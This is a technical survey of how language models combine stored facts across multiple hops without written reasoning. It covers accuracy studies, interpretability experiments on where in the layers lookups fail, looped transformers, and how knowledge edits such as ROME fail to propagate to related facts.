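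### Facts that models already know

Larger models do much better with facts they learned in their original training. A test from January 2026 used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The bridge is the number 86, and the answer is radon. Such pairings are arbitrary, so training text is unlikely to contain the answer. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

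| Model, answering immediately | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. It carries no information about the answer, and the model doesn't write any of it, but each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute before it responds. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance, with or without filler or repetition.

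The Gemini scores are uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. The researcher who ran the test instead started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model might still have done some reasoning that didn't show up in the response. The researcher put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for hidden reasoning, and a model that was writing out its steps should not have failed at four hops. The unusual set-up could also have lowered the scores.

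Missing knowledge explains few of the errors, at least for the newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. GPT-4 may have known fewer of the facts, so its 9.7% result may be partly due to missing knowledge.

Looking up two facts separately and adding them is easier than using one to find the other. In January 2023, a forecasting question asked whether a language model would be able, by 2026, to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, without writing out any steps. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the right sum in all 128 attempts. A harder version asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, so the model had to use the sum to find the element. Gemini 3 Pro got this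 right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4.5 got it wrong every time.

### The same questions from memory and from the prompt

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between stored facts and facts in the prompt. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, using 30 relations that each have a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. To limit shortcuts, they dropped any chain where Wikidata directly linked two non-neighbouring items, or where an earlier item's name contained a later one. This left 200 chains of each length.

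They then tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off. In the memory condition, a model had to answer from its weights, and the researchers counted only chains for which it had correctly answered a separate question about each fact. In the prompt condition, they listed the facts in the prompt but gave every item an invented name, so that the model couldn't use its memory. They also mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right chain from its start.

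| Facts in the chain | From memory | From the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 37% to 64% | 100% |
| Three | not comparable here | at least 94% |
| Four | at most 12% | 81% for Kimi |
| Six | 2% to 6% | 4% to 29% |

Every fact in the memory condition was known, so the compositionality gap is the share of wrong answers. At two hops it ranged from 36%, as in the worked example above, to 63%. Accuracy from memory kept falling as the chains got longer. Accuracy in the prompt condition stayed high for longer, but Kimi's still dropped from 99% at three facts to 58% at five. When Detkov and colleagues listed the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory, accuracy at six facts rose to between 36% and 71%.

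Models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. In a separate test, Detkov and colleagues gave the same models a list of the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. The two-step task is harder than following a chain of film directors because each point has several neighbours and the model has to rule out points that are also one step away.

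Smaller models struggle to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that includes Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of text. The prompt listed three people with their birth years. It then listed three more people, each described only as born in the same year as a named person from the first group. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

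Almost every model stayed within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements. With that much background text, transformers of every size could still retrieve a directly stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time, so reading the prompt wasn't the obstacle. But these were base models, which had no further training to follow instructions or reason, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill.

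### Why the results differ

Put side by side, the two-hop scores look contradictory. None of the models below wrote out any reasoning.

| Models | Source of the two facts | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | Both from finetuning, in separate documents | Chance |
| Llama 3 8B | One from finetuning, one from original training | About 20% |
| GPT-4 | Both from original training | 9.7% |
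| Gemini 3 Pro | Both from original training | 46%, or 60% with filler |
| DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models | Both from original training, each confirmed | 37% to 64% |
| DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models | Both in the prompt | 100% |
| 8-billion-parameter base transformers | Both in the prompt | About 50%, against 33% for guessing |

Much of the spread comes from how the models learned the facts. In the invented chains, Hay appears in only two facts, once as an answer and once as the subject of a question, while Scala appears in both roles across a vast number of texts. A model may need that variety before it can use an item as a bridge between facts, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed varied biographies before they could answer questions about people. Varied wording alone is not enough, since Balesni and colleagues tried 30 wordings per fact without success. They have no firm explanation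 for why one real fact makes so much difference.

Scores also depend on the type of bridge. In the 2024 test, questions with a country as the bridge were far easier than those with a year. The January 2026 questions mostly used numbers as bridges, while Detkov and colleagues used popular people, films and places. A score of 46% on one set of questions may therefore reflect more skill than 64% on another.

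Larger models generally do better with real facts and with facts in the prompt, though the trend is uneven. Claude Opus 4, for example, outscored the newer Opus 4.5 on the January questions. When both facts were invented, size made no visible difference, and GPT-4o failed as completely as Llama 3 8B.

Changing the prompt can affect a score as much as switching to a new model. Adding filler to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions by 14 points and nearly doubled Opus 4's score. A low score without such help shows that a model doesn't combine the facts under those conditions, but not that it is unable to.

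Counting only known facts raises accuracy, from 20% to about 31% for Llama 3 8B, while removing shortcuts lowers it. Detkov and colleagues removed items that Wikidata links directly, but two items can appear together in many texts without such a link, so their figures of 37% to 64% may still include some memorised answers.

### The newest models

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, follows longer chains of facts than its predecessors. One informal comparison gave 24 handwritten prompts to Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Four of the prompts asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one Belgrade's airport is named after. Each version after the first replaced a name with a description, which added a fact to recall.

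| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra was never worse than Sol on any of the 24 prompts. The comparison suggests a limit of four or five hops for Astra and two or three for Sol, but these are rough figures from a few unusual questions. There was no separate check that the models knew each fact, and Astra may have skipped some steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar pattern on a larger set of tasks that models had to solve without written reasoning. Astra did much better than earlier models on those that require several steps in sequence, including look-ups over several hops.

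Astra's design may be part of the reason. It is a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers more than once and so has more than one chance to look up a fact. Looping alone was not enough in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which tested small models on two-hop questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer and a looped one both answered almost none. Two versions of a modified looped model, which passes the bridge entity to the second loop as a token, answered nearly all of them when trained to predict only the answers. When Zhang and Chen trained this model to predict every token, as language models normally do, its accuracy rose and then declined.

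### Whether "curse" still fits

Balesni and colleagues called the failure the "two-hop curse" in the first version of their paper, by analogy with the reversal curse. The revised version has a more cautious title and reports the success with one real fact. For facts from a model's original training, "curse" is now misleading, because models combine many such facts and the best models have improved quickly. A gap remains, and it grows with each extra hop.

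When a model learns one of the facts through finetuning, whether it fails to combine that fact with what it already knows depends on the finetuning method. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters new facts that led to things they already knew, such as a person's new country and that country's head of state. Before this training, the models correctly answered 51% to 54% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, about the original facts. After ordinary finetuning, they correctly answered about 30% of such questions about the new facts. Changing the training objective raised this to between 62% and 71%, without training on any two-hop examples. Shi concludes that the models could reason with the new facts all along, but ordinary finetuning had stored them in the wrong form.

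In Shi's experiments, however, the bridge was always something the model already knew. The only complete failure in these studies occurred when both facts were new and came from separate documents, and neither Shi's method nor the tests of the newest models cover that case. For example, a company might finetune a model on a policy that forbids deleting customer records and on a separate document that lists "cr_07" as the table holding those records. The model could state either fact on request and still delete the table during a clean-up, because nothing in the task mentions customers. No study here tested such an agent, but the measurements support putting both facts in the prompt, or having the model write down what the table contains before it acts.

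## Why the second fact is not reached inside the network

Within one forward pass, information can only move upwards through the layers. To answer a two-hop question, a model has to find the bridge entity in one layer and look up the second fact in the layers above it. If only the lower layers hold that fact, the lookup fails. Experiments on large models and small, purpose-built ones suggest that models get many two-hop questions wrong for this reason.

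### One question, layer by layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" through six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared prompts that each model completed correctly with prompts it got wrong despite knowing both facts. To read an activation, they copied it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. In early layers, this method detects names that the logit lens misses.

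When a model answers correctly, John Lennon typically becomes readable first, at the last token of "Imagine". Attention then carries information from there to the final word, "is", where Yoko Ono becomes readable. The table shows the average layer at which each step first appeared in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Step | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge readable at "Imagine" | Layer 8.9 | Layer 11.9 |
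| Information reaches the last word | Layer 10.2 | Layer 7.5 |
| Correct answer readable at the last word | Layer 13.5 | Layer 17.2 |

When the model answered incorrectly, information tended to leave "Imagine" about four layers before the bridge had formed there. Biran and colleagues concluded that the model often retrieves the first fact too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold what the second step needs.

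The timings alone are weak evidence for this. The bridge was readable in only 46% of cases in either column, and the test behind the middle row was looser for wrong answers, since any change in the output counted. The bridge formed later in failures in four of the six models, and in one of those the difference was 0.2 layers. The correct answer was also readable at the last word in 33% to 65% of failures, so some models retrieved the second fact but did not output it.

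### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues ran a more direct test, called back-patching. They recorded an activation in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same word in an earlier layer. An activation that represents John Lennon then passes through layers that may store who his spouse is. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and on which word they patched.

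Those figures assume the best choice of layers for each question. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. Nobody knows in advance which pair will work, so back-patching is not a practical remedy.

It also gives the activation both access to facts stored in lower layers and more layers of computation, so a corrected answer isn't enough to tell which of these the model had lacked. Researchers can separate the two by training small models from scratch, because they then control every fact in the training data and every form in which it appears.

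### Why a model needs two copies of a fact

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. The training data also included two-hop questions, each combining two facts, but these questions used only 95% of the facts, the familiar ones. The other 5%, the unfamiliar ones, appeared only on their own.

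After 14,000 training steps the model had memorised its training data, but it had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions about familiar facts correctly. Its accuracy on these questions then climbed to nearly 100% over roughly 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On questions that combined two unfamiliar facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

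Activation patching and the logit lens showed that the layers up to the fifth now looked up the first fact, and the upper three used the bridge to look up the second. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of the second fact.

Training eventually favours this arrangement because it requires the model to store fewer items. Memorising everything separately would mean storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, or 313,600 items in total. Storing each single fact twice takes at most 80,000. Training included a penalty on large weights, which gradually pushes a model towards the solution that stores less. But a second copy of a fact only reduces the amount stored if the training questions use that fact as a second hop. They never use an unfamiliar fact that way, so the upper layers don't store it.

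The same model design succeeded with unfamiliar facts when the task was to compare two people's ages. That task also takes two facts, but each can be looked up without the other, so the lower layers can retrieve both at once and the upper layers can compare them. This may be why Claude Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers but could not use such a sum to look up an element.

### Which of the two facts has to be familiar

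When both facts are unfamiliar, we can't tell which one caused a failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used nearly the same set-up and tested all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar facts. The last column gives results for a looped model with two passes.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 100% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Over 80% | 97% |
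| Familiar | Unfamiliar | About 0% | 97% |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | About 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model could answer a question when it had seen the first fact only on its own, but not when it had seen the second fact only on its own. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found the same when it removed certain facts from second place in the training questions but left them in other roles. Its model then failed on questions that needed those facts in second place. The more often a fact had appeared in second place, the sooner the model learned to answer questions that ended with it.

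### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* first tested whether the bridge was the problem. Its entities were invented, but real ones make the test easier to follow. Suppose the model has reached John Lennon through "the performer of Imagine". The test replaced the resulting activation with one that had reached him by another route, such as "Julian Lennon's father", and checked whether the model still named the right spouse.

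Early in training, this swap usually led to a wrong answer. It then began to work for activations taken from familiar facts, and later for those from unfamiliar ones. Each improvement coincided with a rise in accuracy on two-hop questions that started with that type of fact. Replacing the activation with noise ruined the answers, which confirmed that the model was using it. By the end of training, the model represented the bridge in much the same way whichever fact had led to it, so the remaining failures had to come from the second step.

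The next test concerned what the upper layers do when the model answers a question about a single fact. By layer 5, the activation at the relation word already represented the answer, and one fixed matrix could convert these activations almost perfectly into those of the final layer. The upper layers were therefore doing little more than turning the answer into output. For two-hop questions, no single matrix worked nearly as well at layer 5, because the upper layers still had to look up the second fact.

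Blocking attention gave the same result. Accuracy on single facts hardly changed when the relation word could not attend to the subject in layers 6 to 8, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero when the second relation could not attend to the bridge in those layers.

A model can learn a fact perfectly and still be unable to use it as a second hop. Training on "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" trains the lower layers to find Yoko Ono and the upper layers to output her name. It does not train the upper layers to look up John Lennon's spouse, which the second hop requires.

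To check this explanation, the researchers supplied the missing practice by training only layers 6 to 8 on the unfamiliar facts, using layer-5 activations for the subject and relation in place of words. Accuracy on both failing combinations rose substantially, even though the training still included no two-hop questions about those facts.

A cruder version trained the upper four layers on the vectors that normally enter the first layer. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was unfamiliar, but fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first fact was unfamiliar. Teaching the upper layers to look up facts can therefore make the model worse at questions it already answered well.

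### Running the same layers twice

A looped model does not need a second copy. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the last four layers used the same weights as the first four, so any fact stored in them was available on both passes. The bridge also reached the second pass in a form that those layers could use. Its activation at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means the same direction) with the activation that the entity's own name produces at layer 1, compared with about zero in the ordinary model.

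The looped scores in the table may be somewhat too high. In an appendix to the same paper, the looped model scored 80% when only the first fact was unfamiliar and 60% when both were. A four-layer version scored only about 10% with two unfamiliar facts. On real facts from Wikidata, a looped model scored 79% when only the second fact was unfamiliar and 66% when both were. That test used an unusually dense set of facts because typical collections contain too few two-hop combinations for grokking to occur.

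In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) settled, at least for small models, the question back-patching had left open. They trained a block of four layers and ran it one, two, four or eight times per answer. With one run, the model never combined unfamiliar facts. It learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data with two runs, and after about 2,000 with four.

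An ordinary eight-layer model, with the same depth and amount of computation as the two-run model, found the bridge for unfamiliar facts but never got from there to the answer. The model needed layers that could retrieve the second fact, and adding layers was not enough to provide that.

In a separate experiment on longer chains, running the loop more times after training let models follow more hops than the training examples contained. Beyond a certain point, more loops made the answers worse.

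These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and Chen, whose plain looped model answered almost no questions about new bridge entities. The results probably differ because the researchers held back different data. In the experiments above, each entity had about 20 facts and only one on average was unfamiliar, so the bridge usually appeared in many other two-hop questions. Zhang and Chen used bridges that had never appeared in a two-hop question. *DiscoLoop* (2026), like their modified model, adds a token-like signal between loops, and it learned faster and generalised better than a plain looped model.

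### Changing the training text instead

An ordinary transformer can also learn to combine unfamiliar facts if its training data shows them in the right form. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) used a smaller version of the same task, with 200 entities. They showed the model each individual fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder added, which moved the relation to the position it occupies as the second hop of a two-hop question. An unmodified eight-layer model then reached full accuracy on two-hop questions about unfamiliar facts. Without the extra examples, its accuracy stayed near zero.

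The method only worked when familiar and unfamiliar facts both appeared in the new format and the training data still included two-hop questions about familiar facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the familiar facts connect the new format to the skill learned from those questions. Their result shows that ordinary transformers can do this, but it is harder to apply to normal writing, where a relation has no fixed position. They also say the format may not transfer.

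In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ordinary sentences. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a friend, an enemy and the usual biographical facts. Every biography appeared in five wordings. For half of the people, the training text also included statements that combined two facts. The other half, the held-out people, appeared only in single-fact biographies, and their friends and enemies were all held-out people too.

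Without combined statements, a small GPT-2 model correctly answered 97% of the single-fact questions but only 1% of the two-hop questions. The table shows two-hop accuracy after adding different kinds of combined statement.

| Combined statements in the training text | People they covered | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge named: "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" | 2% | 2% |
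| Bridge left out: "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds | 68% | 1% |
| Both kinds, also written as structured records | 76% | 1% |

Naming the bridge did not help on its own, probably because the model can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane", which it has just read, without identifying the friend. Leaving out her name prevents this.

The failure on held-out people is well supported. The combined statements took up most of the training text and left less room for biographies, so in some versions the model knew as few as 37% of the single facts about these people. But when Karmim and colleagues counted only questions for which the model knew both facts, it still scored 0% on held-out people in every version. Larger GPT-2 models trained without combined statements failed in the same way, as did a Llama-style model trained with them.

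The 76% is harder to interpret because the combined statements covered the same people as the test questions, so the model may have memorised some of the answers. If it was combining facts, its score should rise when only questions for which it had learned both facts are counted, but the score fell to 60%. If the two figures are comparable, the model did better when it was missing a fact, which points to memorised answers. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

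### The cost of longer chains

Models also need more training examples to learn longer chains. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 kinds of relation. They measured how many practice questions a model needed before it could answer at least 80% of new ones correctly.

| Hops | Practice questions needed | With easier questions first |
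|---|---|---|
| Two | Base amount | – |
| Three | 10 times as many | 2 times |
| Four | 100 times as many | 5 times |

The number of possible combinations seems to be the main cause. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible two-step chains and 160,000 four-step ones. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the base amount of training data was enough for four-step chains. Training on shorter chains first helped because the model could build each new look-up on those it had already learned. Mixing short and long chains from the start helped far less.

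Inside the four-hop model, probes and activation patching showed one bridge after another forming in successively higher layers. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ needed for $k$ hops, assuming that the choice of starting person does not affect where the model's attention goes:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the length of the activation vectors and $H$ the number of attention heads per layer. The bound shows that a model of fixed width eventually needs more layers as chains get longer, but it sets no practical limit. For the small GPT-2 with 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't require a second layer until the chain exceeds that many hops. The evidence that models need a layer or two per hop comes from the experiments.

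### From small models to frontier models

Frontier models combine many well-known facts that nobody deliberately taught them to combine. The small-model account can explain this, because ordinary text uses well-known facts in many roles. Articles state who John Lennon married, and they also mention the wives of singers and songwriters without naming the men. Training on both kinds of text favours storing the fact in the upper layers as well. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts in two 8-billion-parameter models had a backup set of layers, deeper than the usual one, which is at least compatible with a second copy.

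The account also fits the finetuning results. When Llama 3 8B combined Nadia's favourite programming language with the name of its creator, the new fact came first and the well-known one second, the order the small models could handle. The new facts also came first in Shi's experiments. The complete failures occurred when both facts were new. Putting a well-known fact first and a new one second should fail too. None of these finetuning studies tested that order, although a knowledge edit to the second fact raises much the same problem.

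Earlier training may also determine which new facts a model can build on. In 2025, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt attributed generalisation from finetuned facts to "extractive structures" that a model learns during its original training. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates active facts, which support further inferences, from inert ones, which a model can only recall. The more easily a linear method could read a fact from the activations before finetuning, the more likely the fact was to be active. This measure predicted which facts would be active better than recall did. However, that study tested statistical guesses about related items, not two-hop look-ups.

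Some evidence from larger models fits this explanation less well. Filler text raises two-hop scores, but it adds positions to the prompt, not layers to the network, so it can't lengthen the sequence of look-ups. The extra positions may give the model more places to find the bridge entity in an early layer, but no one has shown this.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that some correct answers show no sign of a bridge. When Llama 3 3B translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite nearly always appeared in the middle layers, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared there. The model seemed to go straight from the film to the year. A second way of reading activations and an intervention on them gave similar results, though these methods could have missed a bridge stored in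 some other form.

The presence of a bridge was only weakly related to accuracy, so going straight to the answer was not a worse method. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that the compositionality gap shrank from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

None of these studies traced a leading model from 2026. The largest model that Biran and colleagues examined had 70 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra handles longer chains, as we would expect from the experiments on looped models, but its accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether looping is the cause.

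If the account holds for large models, the order of the facts matters for the company that trains a model on its own deletion policy. The contents of the table "cr_07" are the first hop and the policy is the second, so stating the policy many times on its own may not be enough. The training text would also need examples that apply the policy to tables without saying what they contain. Karmim and colleagues' results suggest that even with these examples, the model might apply the policy only to the tables they mention.

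## Edited facts and the consequences that do not follow

A company that has trained a model on its deletion policy may later change the policy. Retraining the model is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge edits, which change a few weights to replace one stored fact. An edited model usually gives the new answer when asked directly. But it often answers related questions as if the old fact were still true, and it may make mistakes about facts that the edit should not have affected.

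### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues based their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on the idea that a feed-forward block works as a key-value memory. At the last token of a subject's name, the block computes a vector called the key. A weight matrix then turns the key into another vector, the value, which carries facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key produces a new value:

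$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

- $W$ is the matrix before the edit, in one chosen layer.
- $k$ is the subject's key, averaged over short random texts that end with the subject's name.
- $v$ is the new value. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
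- $C$ equals $KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records which directions the layer's keys commonly share.

The term $v - Wk$ is the difference between the output the edit requires and the current output. Multiplying $W_{\text{new}}$ by $k$ cancels the fraction and leaves exactly $v$. Many matrices map $k$ to $v$, and ROME uses the one with the smallest squared error on the layer's other key-value pairs.

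A question that reaches the fact through a different key, $k'$, gets only part of the change:

$$W_{\text{new}}k' = Wk' + f\,(v - Wk), \qquad f = \frac{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k'}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

The fraction $f$ measures how much the two keys overlap. If $C$ is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, $f$ equals their cosine similarity. Suppose "Seattle" scores 4 points more than "Paris" before the edit, whichever key the question produces, and the edit shifts this difference by 6 points in favour of "Paris" for the original key. If scores change in proportion to the layer's output, the results are as follows.

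| Overlap with the edited key | Change in favour of Paris | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same key) | 6 points | Paris leads by 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 points | Paris leads by 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 points | Seattle leads by 1 |
| 0 | None | Seattle leads by 4 |

A question about "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" doesn't mention the Space Needle by name, so its key may overlap only slightly with the edited key. A question about the landmarks of Paris starts from the key for Paris, so an edit, like an ordinary training sentence, tends to work in only one direction.

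The same fraction applies to facts that should not change. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce the same key, because the words after the name cannot affect it. The whole change therefore reaches the question about the architect, and only a careful choice of $v$ can keep that answer intact.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap in GPT-J for 500 facts. The cosine similarity between the keys from the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Accuracy on reworded questions fell with it. Cosine similarity leaves out $C$, so these figures only approximate $f$.

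### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by tracing where the model seemed to recall facts. Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not predict where an edit would work. At ROME's default layer in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there more strongly, with a correlation of −0.13. Tracing placed many facts well outside the usual editing range, yet ROME achieved over 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. When Hase and colleagues designed a version of the editing task to match the tracing experiment, tracing predicted success to some extent, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

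A likely reason is that an edit can succeed without erasing the old fact. Each layer adds to the same running vector, so a strong enough addition in one layer can outweigh a fact stored in another. He et al. found that the original answer was still among the model's ten most probable tokens after 46% of edits, and suggest that the new fact competes with the old one instead of replacing it.

The choice of layer to edit matters much more for questions that require using two facts in sequence, one of them edited. He et al. edited either the first or the second fact and had GPT-J answer such questions without writing out its reasoning.

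| Layers edited | Reworded question about the edited first fact | Two-hop, first fact edited | Two-hop, second fact edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 39.8% |

The model looks up the second fact in later layers, so an edit at layer 5 is too early to help with that lookup. Writing the fact into six layers solved much of this problem but caused others. On a separate set of facts, GPT-J preferred the correct answer about similar subjects 76.3% of the time after an edit at layer 5, but only 17.0% after the six-layer edit. Its writing also became much more repetitive.

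Some of the wrong answers came from the edit being too strong. The edited model often gave the new fact itself instead of using it to find the final answer. After an edit to the first fact at layer 5, GPT-J answered 85 two-hop questions correctly. When He and colleagues removed the answer to the first hop from its options, it answered 121 correctly. The same step before editing raised the count only from 121 to 125.

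### MQuAKE and the model that was never consistent

If a model learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as British prime minister, it should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the *MQuAKE* benchmark from questions of this kind. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, kept those for which GPT-J could recall every fact, and had ChatGPT write three versions of a question about each chain. They then changed one or more of the facts. In one case, the edits made James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moved the University of Glasgow, his employer, to Beijing. The model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville when asked for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered. The model succeeded if it answered any one of the three versions correctly.

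The results for GPT-J were poor, both for ROME and for MEMIT, a successor that edits several layers.

| | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions answered | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

GPT-J failed 92.6% of the questions after editing with ROME, but the edits don't account for all of these failures. Before editing, it failed 59.5% of the original questions, even though it could recall every fact behind them. Editing methods can't be expected to remove this compositionality gap.

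Even the fall from 40.5% to 7.4% may overstate the damage from editing. Before the edit, GPT-J could have answered some questions through a shortcut, such as a direct association between *WALL-E* and Emeryville, where Pixar is based. No text links *WALL-E* to Beijing, so after the edit the model has to combine the facts.

A model that names Sunak as prime minister and then Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife has failed to carry the change through, if it knows who Sunak's wife is. If it could never work out whom a prime minister was married to, the edit has not made it inconsistent. A test therefore has to check that the model recalls the new fact and the other facts in the chain, and that it can answer similar questions about facts from its original training. Shi's experiments included such questions about original training facts, so the drop in two-hop accuracy after ordinary finetuning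 is better evidence of failed propagation than a low score alone.

### Six tests of an edit's ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the changes that an edit should cause in related facts. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has four tests for facts that should change and two for facts that should not. Most of the examples below assume an edit that makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister. The Preservation test needs a relation that can have several answers, so its example uses a different edit.

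| Test | Question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation: a fact that follows from the relation itself | Which office does Keir Starmer hold? | Prime minister of the UK |
| Compositionality I: a further fact about the new answer | In what year was the UK's prime minister born? | 1962 |
| Compositionality II: the edited fact, reached from another subject | Who heads the government of the country whose capital is London? | Keir Starmer |
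| Subject aliasing: another name for the subject | Who is Britain's prime minister? | Keir Starmer |
| Preservation, also called forgetfulness: other correct answers to the same question | After an edit gives a woman a new brother, who are her other siblings? | The same people as before |
| Relation specificity: an unrelated fact about the subject | What is the UK's capital? | London |

In the original experiments, the best method put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Zhong and colleagues had similar success with MeLLo, which stores new facts outside the model, splits each question into steps and checks every intermediate answer against the stored facts.

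The RippleEdits benchmark normally counts a question only if the edit itself worked, so its scores need careful reading. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tried 100 edits under various conditions, and between 18 and 99 passed this check, depending on the condition. The paper warns against comparing the average scores directly, since each covers a different set of edits. A method that successfully edits only easy facts could score higher than one that successfully edits nearly every fact.

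As of mid-2026, editing a fact in a model's weights still changed related facts unreliably. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits. On average, the edited model gave the new answer for 62.53% of the facts that should have changed and lost 64.74% of the facts that should have stayed the same. A fact counted as lost only if GPT-J knew it before the edit, but the second percentage is of all the facts that should have stayed the same. If GPT-J did not know some of these, it lost a higher share of the facts it did know.

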